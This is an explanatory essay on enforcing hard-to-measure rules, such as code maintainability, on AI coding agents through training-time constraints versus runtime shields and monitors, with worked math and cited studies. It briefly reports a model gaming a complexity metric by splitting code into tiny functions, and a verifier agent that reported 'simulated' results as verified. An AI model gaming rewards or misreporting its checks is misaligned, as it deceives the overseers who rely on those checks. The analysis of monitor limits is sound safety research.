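# Hindsight judgment in AI training and in shields that block actions

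## Judging an action before it runs and after

Developers who want an AI system to follow a rule can train it until it rarely breaks the rule, or they can add a check that blocks bad actions before they run. For many rules either method works, because the action itself shows whether it breaks the rule. A command to delete the customer database, for example, is plainly out of bounds. With other rules, a breach may become clear only from its consequences, after an expert has spent a day studying it, or when new evidence turns up. The check has to decide before any of this information is available, whereas training can use a judgment made later.

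This difference leads to an argument that training is the better place to enforce some of these rules. The argument has six premises, and whether they hold depends a good deal on the rule.

### The running example

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. Suppose a company puts one in charge of a codebase, with daily feature requests and bug reports to handle and a standing instruction to keep the code maintainable. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, defines maintainability as making a codebase easy and low-risk to change over time. Whether an edit obeys the instruction therefore depends partly on changes that nobody has requested yet.

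Companies train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard set-up. At each step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets back a number called the reward. Training aims for the highest expected value of the return, R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy is the rule for choosing an action from what the agent observes; in a language model, the trained weights encode it. In the example, an action is an edit, and the reward might be 1 for a finished change that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails.

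That reward leaves out maintainability, so the company adds a limit that the agent must not make the code harder to maintain. This is a hard-to-measure limit, meaning a rule for which no tool can reliably detect a violation when the agent acts. A single edit can violate it, and so can a pattern of edits that each do little harm but together do a lot, such as pasting the same validation code into thirty files.

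The company could enforce the limit with a shield, a component that checks each proposed edit and can block or replace it before it runs. Alshiekh and colleagues built their shield from rules in formal logic, such as a rule that the water in a tank must never fall below one litre. Nobody has such a formula for maintainable code, so the company's shield would most likely be a second language model that reads each edit.

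Or the company could use a training-time constraint, which works on the policy itself. Among the policies that keep violations under a bound, training looks for the one with the highest expected return:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here C is the number of violations in a task and d is the bound on its average. With d = 0.02, the agent may commit an average of one violation in fifty tasks. Someone has to count the violations, and can do so long after the agent acts. A hindsight judgment is a verdict made after the action, based on its outcome, an expert review or later evidence. For example, an engineer who has just lost a week to a problem in the billing module might mark the edit that caused it, six months after the edit was made.

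### Why nobody can read maintainability off an edit

Tests, the obvious way to judge an agent's code, miss some of the damage it does. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed functions from real repositories, had agents rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed the existing tests. They then gave an agent the same follow-on task twice, once on the human original and once on the rewrite. The agents mostly did worse on the rewrites. In the worst case, the model GLM 4.7 solved 45.2% of the follow-on tasks on human code and 32.0% on its own rewrites. Standard code metrics, such as the number of independent paths through a function, mostly failed to explain the difference. Small changes in input validation and error handling explained more of it.

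In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,996 maintenance tasks twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from code that the agent had already modified. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from code they had modified. But two-thirds of those modified codebases already failed tests from earlier tasks. The disadvantage disappeared when the modified code passed all of those tests.

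So a good part of the damage was broken functionality, which a computer can detect before an edit is accepted if somebody has written the right tests. The agents in the experiment never saw these tests. The two studies disagree about code that does pass. One possible reason is that the developers' own patches in the second study were small, changing a median of 17 lines, which leaves less room for subtle problems than the multi-file tasks where GLM 4.7 did badly. Either way, the hard-to-measure part of maintainability seems smaller than one might expect from the word, and a company should run its tests before it considers hindsight judgment.

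Some of what remains can be known only later. Pan and colleagues looked for properties of an agent's earlier change that were associated with success on the next task. The clearest was whether the change had already touched the functions that the next task would need. Among tasks that agents failed when starting from the developers' code, a one-standard-deviation increase in this overlap was associated with 2.2 times the odds of solving the task when starting from the agents' own code. But the researchers computed the overlap from the developers' next patch, which an agent cannot have when it makes the earlier change.

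Models can also learn to game a metric once it is part of the reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the maker of the coding tool Cursor trains its model. It gives the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to get a better complexity score.

### From proposal to retraining

One edit in the example passes through these stages:

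| Time after the proposal | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Proposed action | The agent drafts an edit to the billing module |
| About 1 second | Blocking deadline | The shield allows or blocks the edit |
| Right after | Execution | The edit goes in, and later edits start to build on it |
| Hours to months | Evidence | Users complain, reviewers read the code, engineers try to extend it |
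| A day to many months | Verdict | Someone records whether the edit broke the limit |
| Hours or more after the verdict | Retraining | The company trains on the verdict and deploys a new version |

The correction delay is the time from the action to the first deployed model that has trained on the hindsight judgment of it.

The one-second deadline for blocking an action is a practical limit, kept short because a shield may have to check every step and the delays add up. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) presents a guard model that takes 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent's own work. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a language-model judge takes 1.2 seconds per call on average, while simple rule checks take a few milliseconds. A company could instead have the shield hold each edit until a human reviewed it, but at a day per review, a task with forty edits would take forty days, and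 the reviewers would still lack the evidence from later months.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a shield that uses a classifier to read an agent's shell commands, web requests and other risky actions before they run. Edits to files inside the project skip the classifier because the check would slow down routine coding and people can review the edits later through version control. This leaves the maintainability of ordinary edits for people to judge afterward. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans in August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

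Expert review can take hours or days. Google's *Speed of Code Reviews*, a guide for its engineers, allows at most one business day for a response to a review request. More thorough judgments take longer. For the benchmark in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, including time defining what counts as code they would merge.

The effects of a bad edit can last for months. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tracked 464,900 code issues that AI assistants had introduced into public repositories and found that 22.7% were still there in the latest version. The share was about the same among issues more than nine months old. One undefined variable, which caused an error whenever that part of the program ran, remained for 42 days. Automatic tools found all these issues, so they were not hard to measure. The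 figures show only how long a bad edit can keep causing problems.

Retraining can be quick by comparison. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor can release a new version of its model every five hours, using reactions that users usually give within an hour of an edit. They expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a complete result. Cursor also tracks the Keep Rate, the share of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the codebase after fixed intervals (Heule and Katz, *Continually improving our agent harness*). This is a coarse hindsight measure, because code can also remain when people are afraid to change it. Fast retraining doesn't make problems appear sooner, so if a problem takes six months to appear, the correction comes at least six months after the action that caused it.

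### What training has that the acting agent lacks

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the problem in 2016, in a model of how to train agents that must never cause a catastrophe. An expert can judge any record of behavior during training, but once the agent is acting, he wrote, "there is no time to wait for a QA engineer" to review what it proposes.

Training cannot give an agent or a shield the evidence that arrives only after the current action runs. The decision-time information x is everything the agent or the shield can observe before an action a runs, and e is the evidence that arrives later. A hindsight judgment H(x, a, e) uses all three, and equals 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The policy chooses a from x alone, and the shield judges the action from x and a, so neither uses e for the current action.

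Training can use earlier actions whose evidence has come in. It can adjust the policy on them directly or use them to fit a learned cost, which estimates from x and a the probability that H will equal 1. Suppose the agent pasted validation code into a new file on 200 past occasions, and reviewers later marked 60 of them as violations. The learned cost of doing it again in similar circumstances is about 0.3. Training can make the agent less inclined to paste, even though nobody knows whether this particular copy will turn out badly.

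Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a forecasting model under this separation. The model reads only news from before a time t and gives a probability p that an event will happen. A second model, with access to later news, determines the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The reward is y·log(p) + (1 − y)·log(1 − p), which heavily penalizes confident wrong forecasts. All the events had resolved before training began, so nobody had to wait for the outcomes. A company could do something similar with old repositories, which already record what happened to many edits, although people and other models wrote most of those edits.

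Recent methods for training agents keep the same boundary. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), a teacher model scores each action using the feedback that the action produced. The student model, which developers will deploy, chooses the action without that feedback.

### The argument in six premises

The case for enforcing a hard-to-measure limit in training needs all of the following.

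1. People judge violations better afterward than beforehand. They could do so for two reasons, and only one of them involves the future. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, and they would have turned down roughly half of those that passed the automatic tests. Those reviewers needed time and expertise, but they did not need to see how the code aged. A shield that could wait a day would have had the same verdict. The premise is stronger where the outcome itself changes the judgment, a difference that *RLHS* (2025) draws between the value people foresee and the value they find in hindsight.

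2. Someone, or some method, can trace the verdict to the decisions responsible. When a module becomes unworkable after 300 edits, "this module is bad" is of little use for training until the blame lands on particular edits. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues the agents' disadvantage grew from 4.0 points after one inherited change to 7.2 after two, so the blame needs dividing almost at once. *RELACE* (2026) offers one way to divide it. The method takes an action the agent has already performed and compares how probable the model finds it with and without the final outcome in view.

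3. Decision-time information predicts violations. If edits that end badly look just like edits that end well, the verdicts can teach the agent nothing except to edit less. For code the evidence is middling. *Will It Survive?* (2026) used features of the text to predict which code somebody would later modify, and scored 0.671 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. Forecasting gives more encouragement. On 293 questions written by people, the model that Turtel and colleagues trained cut its average squared error from 0.247 to 0.179. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the untrained model was barely better than a shrug.

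4. A shield cannot gain the same benefit. On its face this is the weakest premise. The learned cost depends only on x and a, and a shield has both, so a company could train the shield on the same verdicts and have it block any edit whose cost exceeds some threshold. For the premise to survive, training the policy must offer something that a trained shield lacks. One candidate is that a policy can plan a whole change differently from the start, where a shield mostly says no to one edit at a time.

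5. The harm done in the meantime is bearable. Until the retrained version arrives, the old one goes on making the same mistake. An agent that makes 50 edits a working day and breaks the limit in 2% of them commits about 130 violations in six months. If these are clumsy functions, the company can clean them up. If each one exposes patient records, the company cannot wait for hindsight at all.

6. The hindsight judgment is sound. As a check on its reviewers, METR also gave them human-written patches that the projects had in fact merged, and they accepted only 68%. The conditions were somewhat artificial, since the reviewers could not run the usual automatic checks and the issues were old. Even so, competent people disagreed about nearly a third of the patches. Random disagreement of this kind mostly slows training down. A consistent bias is worse, because training will teach it to the agent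 along with everything else.

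## What can be known before an action and what only afterward

Suppose an engineer marks an edit to the billing module as a violation six months after a shield allowed it. She has three advantages over the shield. She knows about later events, such as the new tax rule that forced her to change the module. She can spend a day on the code, while the shield had a second. She can also compare the edit with three hundred others.

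Any of these would make her the better judge, as premise 1 requires. But that isn't enough to justify training, because a company could give some of these advantages to the shield. If the action can wait, the company can often give the shield more time and expertise, though not facts from the future. It can also have the shield keep running counts of what it has allowed, but judging a pattern of edits is different from judging any one of them.

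### Planning around facts that have not arrived

A shield can sometimes do without later evidence if somebody can describe in advance everything that might happen. Alshiekh and colleagues build their shield from a rule and an abstraction of the environment. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The abstraction is a simplified model of how the environment may respond to each action. It can leave out most details, but it must include every response that could occur.

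The researchers turn the rule and the abstraction of the environment into a game. On each turn, the environment picks any response that the abstraction permits, and the system picks an action. The system loses if play ever reaches a state that breaks the rule. An algorithm then finds the winning region, the set of states from which the system can always avoid losing, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every permitted response leaves the system inside that region.

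A shield can block an action long before anything has gone wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake well before the edge. In their water tank example, the level must stay below 100 litres, up to 2 litres can flow in per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. A tank at 94 litres is still within the limit, but six more litres could flow in before the valve can close, which would bring it to 100.

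A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or after it chooses, by checking the action and replacing it with a safe one if necessary. Checking after the choice suits a coding agent better, since nobody can list all the edits a language model might write. It also works on an agent that has finished training.

The shield is guaranteed to prevent every violation and to block an action only if, according to the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation. This guarantee no longer holds if the environment does something the abstraction ruled out.

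A few inequalities cover what can happen in a water tank, but for the billing module, somebody would have to list the feature requests of the next two years. For almost any edit, a list broad enough to be safe would include some request that makes the edit look bad, so the shield would block nearly everything. Better software has not removed this obstacle. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a library that constructs a shield in a few lines of Python, but the user still has to supply the model of the environment.

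### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Without a model of the future, a shield has only the record so far and the proposed action. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that have only this information. They watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

"Safety" has a technical meaning here. Write P(σ) if a run σ obeys the rule. The rule is a safety property if, whenever a run σ breaks it, some finite beginning σ′ of that run is already beyond repair:

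if not P(σ), then there is a finite beginning σ′ of σ such that not P(τ) for every run τ that starts with σ′

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. Once a program has read a file and then sent a message, nothing it does later can make the run acceptable. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file yet.

The proof depends on the fact that a monitor can't observe future steps. Suppose a run would break the rule if it ended now but could still satisfy it later. If the monitor halts the run, it may stop one that would have satisfied the rule. If it lets the run continue, the program may end without taking another step, leaving the rule broken. A halting monitor can therefore enforce a rule exactly only when this situation never comes up.

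Liveness properties are rules that any finite run can still go on to satisfy, such as "Remove every temporary workaround eventually." An agent that has left a workaround in place for a year has not broken this rule, because it could remove the workaround tomorrow. A company can fix this by setting a deadline of, say, thirty days. An agent that misses the deadline breaks the new rule on a definite date, so the new rule is a safety property.

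A monitor may be unable to enforce even a safety property. Schneider considers the safety property that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. No monitor that works by halting the program can enforce this, because halting the program doesn't stop the clock.

Many hard-to-measure limits have the same problem. One example is a rule that no edit may cause an engineer an extra week of work within a year. A breach would show by a definite date, so this too is a safety property. But the breach is complete only once the engineer has done the extra work, and the shield controls only the agent's edits. It would have to act months earlier, and determining when to act would require the model of the future that nobody has.

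Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors they call edit automata, which can halt a program, suppress its actions or insert new ones. An edit automaton can hold back a program's actions while the program continues as if they had run. Once the whole sequence is acceptable, the automaton releases the actions together, much as a database commits a transaction.

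Ligatti and colleagues proved that a monitor that can hold back actions and release them later can enforce every reasonable "renewal property". A renewal property is a rule under which an infinite run is valid exactly when it has infinitely many valid beginnings. "Reasonable" means roughly that a computer can check each finite run and that doing nothing is allowed. These properties include all the reasonable safety properties and some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program which does anything at all must eventually perform an audit. The monitor enforces this rule by holding every action until the program performs the audit.

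Software teams can already let an agent make forty edits on a separate branch, a working copy that users never touch, and merge them only after the tests pass and a reviewer agrees. Reviewing all the edits together at the end may take a day, while reviewing each one separately would take forty days.

Holding back an action works only if the evidence can arrive in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it, because there is no reply unless the email is sent. Similarly, users cannot complain about an edit that is still on a branch.

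*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) sorts actions into four kinds: those a monitor can both insert and block, those it can only insert, those it can only block, and those it can only observe. A monitor can block an email, but it cannot write one on the program's behalf. Similarly, a shield can block the merging of an edit but can only observe the customer's request next March that turns the edit into a problem.

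### The error floor

Most hard-to-measure limits leave a shield with a probability. Let q be the chance that hindsight judgment will find a violation, given the decision-time information x and the proposed action a:

q = P(H = 1 | x, a)

The learned cost is an estimate of q. Even if the estimate is perfect, the shield must either allow or block the action. It is wrong with probability q if it allows the action and 1 − q if it blocks it. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a shield that blocks with probability b is wrong with probability b(1 − q) + (1 − b)q, which always lies between q and 1 − q. So any yes-or-no prediction is wrong with probability at least min(q, 1 − q).

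In the earlier example of pasted validation code, q was about 0.3. Given 100 new edits of this kind, a shield that allows them all lets through about 30 violations, and one that blocks them all makes about 70 false blocks. No shield with the same information can average fewer than about 30 errors, however capable its model. The engineer who looks back six months later can judge every edit correctly because she can see which copies caused trouble.

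More information before the action lowers the floor on errors. Suppose the company gives the shield its list of planned work, and 40 of the 100 edits touch validation rules that someone plans to change soon. Of those 40 edits, 24 (60%) turn out to be violations, compared with 6 (10%) of the other 60, so the total is still 30. The shield can now block the 40 risky edits and allow the rest. It would wrongly block 16 edits and miss 6 violations, which lowers the floor from 30 errors to 22.

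Counting errors this way treats a missed violation as no worse than a false block. If it is ten times worse, the shield should block whenever q exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. Even the 60 safer edits exceed that threshold, so the shield should block all 100. This produces 70 false blocks, for a total penalty of 70. The selective shield makes about a third as many errors, but its penalty is slightly higher at 76, with 16 for its false blocks and 60 for its 6 misses. When missed violations are much worse than false blocks and q is rarely close to zero, a good shield will therefore block a great deal of acceptable work.

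The same floor applies to a trained policy, which also acts without the later evidence. If the policy keeps pasting, it will keep breaking the limit 30% of the time. It could instead put the code in one shared function, for which q might be 0.02. A shield could make the same substitution if it could write the replacement.

This means that new facts alone add little to the case for training, although they are the one advantage no shield can have. The policy and the shield can both get a better estimate of q from earlier cases, and premise 1 leaves open which of them would use it better.

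### Buying time and expertise

A shield can also do worse than the floor by failing to use available information. For example, it might have access to the list of planned work but no time to read it. More effort can close this kind of gap.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that analyzes upcoming choices before the agent reaches them, so the agent doesn't have to wait. A robot driving down a corridor, for example, has no decision to make until the next junction. While it drives, the shield computes the chance of a collision within the next k steps for each direction the robot could take there, allowing for all the ways that other robots might move. At the junction, the shield blocks any direction that is too risky. The threshold depends on the safest direction available, so at least one always remains open. Earlier shields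 of this kind had to analyze every combination of state and action in advance, which is impractical in a large environment.

Pranger and Könighofer write the quantity that such a shield needs as a risk. For an action a in a state s, and with a horizon of h steps, it is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and m(s′) is the lowest achievable chance of reaching an unsafe state from s′ in the remaining h − 1 steps. In their sample code, the horizon is 15 steps and the shield treats an action as unsafe if its risk exceeds 0.05. This is close to q, except that it comes from a model of the environment instead of past verdicts, and it assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on.

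The method has limits that matter for a coding agent. Könighofer and colleagues cannot guarantee that the computation will finish before the robot reaches the junction, so the robot must be able to wait. Their shield also looks only k steps ahead, so a choice that looks safe within those steps can still leave the robot with no safe options later. A billing edit may not cause trouble for six months. The robot's options at the junction are few and known in advance, but nobody knows what the agent's next edit will be until the agent has written it. For code, a hold before merging is the more natural way to allow time for the check.

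Könighofer and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of the video game Snake, with and without a shield. The shielded agents did better during training, but in most experiments they behaved less safely once the shield was removed than agents trained without one. This happened even when the researchers gave the agent a negative reward for each blocked action. A company that shields its agent during training should therefore expect to keep the shield afterward.

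Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on how many mistakes a more careful check would catch. In a November study, reported in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, they examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several language-model agents work together. For each run, they recorded where the error entered, when it became visible, and whether anything in the record contradicted it along the way.

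In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run, or 5.5 steps. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs that found a similar pattern of early errors and late symptoms.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. In one of these, an agent assigned to verify the results noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

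For a shield, the timing of this evidence matters more than the total:

| When evidence against the error appeared | Runs | What a careful shield could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Already there when the error entered | 32 | Blocked the original action |
| Later, but before the failure | 36 | Blocked some of the steps that followed |
| Not before the failure | 27 | Nothing, on the evidence in the run |

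On these figures, a shield could have caught about a third of the errors by checking the information available before the action more carefully. In those cases, the advantage of hindsight did not come from knowing what happened afterward.

It is reasonable to treat it as an upper estimate, because a language model, Anthropic's Claude, did all the annotation, and the researchers report no measure of agreement with human annotators. They did compare their results with existing human labels of the decisive mistake, and the two were within one step of each other in 52 of 88 runs. The labels answer a slightly different question, so some disagreement is expected.

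More important for a shield, the annotator read whole runs from a collection of failures, and a contradiction is much easier to notice when the reader knows something went wrong. The study also includes no successful runs for comparison. If successful runs contain just as many loose contradictions, a shield that blocked actions because of them would make many false blocks. The tasks were also mostly questions with a known right answer. A careful reader probably has less evidence when judging whether code will be easy to change.

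The study also shows that catching one bad step can help very little. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, and the agents responded to trouble in 34, usually by planning again or retrying. None of these responses fully removed the mistake. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the old one, so the same problem came back in another form. A shield that only refuses an edit could easily have the same result.

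### Seeing many cases together

When the violation is a pattern, such as the thirty pasted copies of the validation code, a shield can handle part of the problem by counting.

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a shield can do by counting. In its example, a company in a bilingual country is hiring a customer service team, and the numbers of speakers of the two languages may differ by no more than 10% of the team's size. Candidates arrive one at a time. A classifier recommends whether to hire each one, and the shield can overrule the recommendation but incurs a penalty when it does.

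The researchers compute the shield backward from the end of the hiring period. A finished sequence of decisions has a further cost of zero if it satisfies the rule and infinity if it does not. At every earlier point, the shield picks the decision with the lowest expected total cost from there on. Because an unbalanced team has infinite cost, the final team is balanced in every run, and the shield overrules the classifier at the lowest expected cost that ensures this. The shield needs only a few counts for each group, not the full history.

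Such a shield can even use hindsight. Equal opportunity, one standard of fairness, compares how often a system accepts qualified people from each group. Whether someone was qualified may become known only after the decision. The shield can then add this information to its counts and use the updated counts for the next candidate, without any training.

The shield cannot turn a judgment about the team into a judgment about the candidate. Late in the process, the company's earlier hires may lead the shield to reject someone whom the classifier recommended and who might have got the job a month earlier.

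*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a shield that intervenes less abruptly. It overrules decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the running average drifts from its target. Suppose two companies should each get half of the advertisements on a website. In one simple version of the method, the shield would overrule a decision for the company that is ahead with probability 3(μ − 0.5)², where μ is that company's share so far. This comes to 3% when the share is 0.6 and 27% when it is 0.8. If the function that sets this probability is chosen suitably, the shield keeps the share within a tolerated range with high probability (a safety property) and brings it to the target in the long run (a liveness property). But each intervention still depends on the history and is not evidence about the merits of the case at hand.

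In the coding example, a shield could refuse the eleventh copy of the validation code. This cap may be sensible, but the eleventh copy is no worse than the third, and refusing it leaves the first ten in place. A reviewer who sees all the copies would ask for one shared function, which means changing ten files that the agent's current edit may not touch.

Someone also has to know what to count. The fairness shields start from a formula that their designers wrote in advance. An engineer reading through 300 edits may notice a pattern that nobody had thought of, such as an agent that handles every unexpected error by silently returning an empty result. Her advantage is in finding the pattern, because once she has described it, the company can add a rule to the shield and the limit is no longer hard to measure for that pattern.

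Counting does not work for another group of rules, because they compare runs that happened with runs that did not. Schneider's example is information flow, which concerns what someone can infer about a secret from a program's behavior. That depends on what the program would have done if the secret had been different, so a monitor that watches only the actual run cannot enforce such a rule exactly. Khoury and Hallé likewise note that monitors cannot, in general, enforce policies that require examining several runs.

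Developers have two ways around this. They can enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file, but the monitor will then also halt programs that read a harmless file and try to send a harmless message. They can also give the shield information about other possible runs. For example, to test whether an agent treats customers differently because of their names, a shield could run the agent again with another name and compare the results. Such a shield goes beyond the monitors that Schneider's theorem covers, and he left open how much this information would add.

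Maintainability can also be a rule of this sort. Patel and colleagues measured the harm by comparing an agent's results on two versions of the same code. To make that comparison before an edit goes in, a shield would need a second version of the code and a task nobody has requested yet. A year later, the company has the real task and can write the second version for any edit it wants to check.

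## How hindsight judgment changes trained behavior

Suppose an engineer traces a lost week of work to a quick patch that the agent made six months ago, and she marks the patch as a violation. Her verdict helps only if training can use it to make similar patches less likely. For that, someone must be able to connect the verdict to a decision (premise 2), and what the agent could see at the time must help predict such verdicts (premise 3).

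### One decision and one verdict

The company needs a record of what the agent saw and did, with the code as it stood at the time. If the record shows today's code instead, a model trained on it could learn to recognize violations from the bug fixes that followed them, which no agent will see when it acts.

The company then adds the verdict to each record and trains a model on many such records to estimate the probability of a violation. It scores the model with the same logarithmic rule that Turtel and colleagues used for forecasts. If 30% of similar patches turn out to be violations, the model gets its best average score by answering 0.30.

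Late verdicts concern choices that an older version of the agent made. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, study training from a fixed set of old records. A new policy may drift toward actions that the records barely cover, where estimates of reward and cost are unreliable. Their method therefore keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior. They warn that records made up mostly of unsafe runs can produce an overly cautious policy, so a company should also keep records of the edits that nobody complained about.

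### Training under a bound

The training-time constraint asks for the highest expected reward, E[R], that keeps the expected cost, E[C], at or below d. A common way to find such a policy is to turn the bound into a price. The Lagrangian of the problem is

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

where π is the policy and the multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price of one violation in units of reward. Training raises L by changing the policy, and adjusts λ until the bound holds.

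Suppose the agent can fix a billing bug in two ways. A quick patch earns 1.0 and has a 0.30 chance of being a violation. A refactor, which restructures the code first, earns only 0.8 because it takes longer, but has a 0.05 chance of being a violation. The company sets d at 0.10.

If the agent patches a fraction p of the time, its violation rate is 0.05 + 0.25p, which reaches 0.10 when p is 0.2. So the best it can do is patch 20% of the time and refactor 80% of the time, for an average reward of 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. The multiplier that goes with this mix is 0.8, the only price at which the two options tie:

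| Price per violation (λ) | Patch: 1.0 − 0.30λ | Refactor: 0.8 − 0.05λ | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.775 | Patch |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.76 | Tie |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.75 | Refactor |

The multiplier also shows what the bound costs the company. Raising d from 0.10 to 0.11 would add 0.008 to the average reward.

Nobody has to work out λ in advance. Gelo and colleagues update it after each batch of training data:

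λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

Here C is the average cost in the batch and α is a step size. With α = 0.1, an agent that always picks the higher-scoring option starts at λ = 0 and patches. Its violation rate is then 0.20 over the bound, so each round raises λ by 0.02, and λ reaches 0.8 after forty rounds. Above 0.8, the agent refactors, the rate drops to 0.05, and each round lowers λ by 0.005. Since λ falls a quarter as fast as it rises, the agent patches for one round for every four it refactors, which gives the 20% mix.

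But if the company stopped training at the wrong moment, it would deploy a version that always patches. Real training changes a policy more gradually, though the policy can still swing around the bound. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) ran two standard methods of this kind on simulated robots, using the true costs. On some tasks the final policy's average cost still exceeded the limit of 25, reaching as much as 29.4. The company should measure the violation rate of the version it plans to release rather than assume that training has enforced the bound.

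Better information can let an agent earn more while committing fewer violations. In the earlier example, a list of planned work separated edits with a 60% chance of being a violation from edits with a 10% chance. Suppose the list does the same for patches, and patches carry the higher risk in 40% of tasks. An agent that refactors in those tasks and patches in the rest earns 0.92 and has a violation rate of 0.08. Both figures are better than those of the random mix, which shows how much premise 3 can matter.

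Because the bound applies to an average, it allows individual violations even under the best policy. Over 1,000 tasks, the 20% mix produces about 60 violations from its 200 patches and 40 from its 800 refactors, which together reach the company's limit of 100. If the company lowered d to 0.05, the agent would never patch, but it would still commit about 50 violations, the minimum for any mix of the two options. The bound also doesn't control where the violations fall, so all 100 could affect the same customer. Low and colleagues require 90% of runs to be acceptable, which also allows one bad run in ten.

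### One verdict for a long run

So far, each verdict has applied to a single decision. More often, an engineer judges the combined result of, say, forty edits, and someone has to work out which edits caused any problems. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for solving it, describes the problem as the shared bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models, and as harder when agents take on longer tasks.

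Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, avoids the problem by giving every step in an attempt the same score. It calculates that score by comparing the attempt's result with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. If one edit in forty did the harm, the other thirty-nine receive the same penalty.

Over enough runs this averages out, since harmless edits also appear in acceptable runs. But *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why it can take a great many runs. The score for a step depends on everything the agent does later, so a good step can end up in a failed run. The group's average also becomes a poor baseline as the run goes on. An agent that has just made a successful web search is far more likely than average to answer correctly, so even pointless steps after the search tend to get good scores. The extra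 runs are easy to get from a simulator, but hard to get when engineers judge the code after six months.

### Inferring the cost of each step

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proposed RLSF, in which an evaluator watches a whole run and then labels segments of it, marking a segment unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. RLSF copies each segment's label onto all of its steps and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. A more obvious method would be to estimate the chance that each step was safe, multiply these chances together, and fit the product to the segment's label, but over a long segment the product shrinks toward zero and training becomes unstable.

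Many of the copied labels are wrong, because a safe step is labeled unsafe whenever it shares a segment with an unsafe step. Unsafe steps are always labeled correctly. The classifier's best estimate of the probability that a step is safe is the share of the step's appearances that fall in safe segments. If opening a configuration file appears 90 times in safe segments and 30 times in unsafe ones, the estimate is 0.75. RLSF treats a step as unsafe if the estimate is below one half. With enough feedback, it may wrongly flag a harmless step that usually accompanies a harmful one, but it will not miss a harmful step. A policy that meets the bound on the learned costs therefore also meets it on the true costs.

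That guarantee depends on each step being either safe or unsafe in itself, which isn't true for most hard-to-measure limits. Pasted validation code with a 0.3 chance of being a violation would appear in safe segments about 70% of the time, so RLSF would treat it as safe and not penalize it. A company should keep the probability instead of rounding it to 0 or 1.

Chirra and colleagues trained policies on the learned costs with a Lagrangian method. In 7 of 11 simulated environments, their agents came within about 80% of the best run that used the true costs. A script that knew the true costs supplied the feedback, and in four of the environments it had to label single steps because the agent touched small obstacles only briefly. To save the evaluator's time, RLSF requests labels only for runs that contain enough unfamiliar situations, so it requests fewer as training goes on. They also trained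 a differently shaped robot on costs learned from the first one, and the results were close to those from the true costs. This suggests that a company could keep using its old verdicts after it replaces the agent's model.

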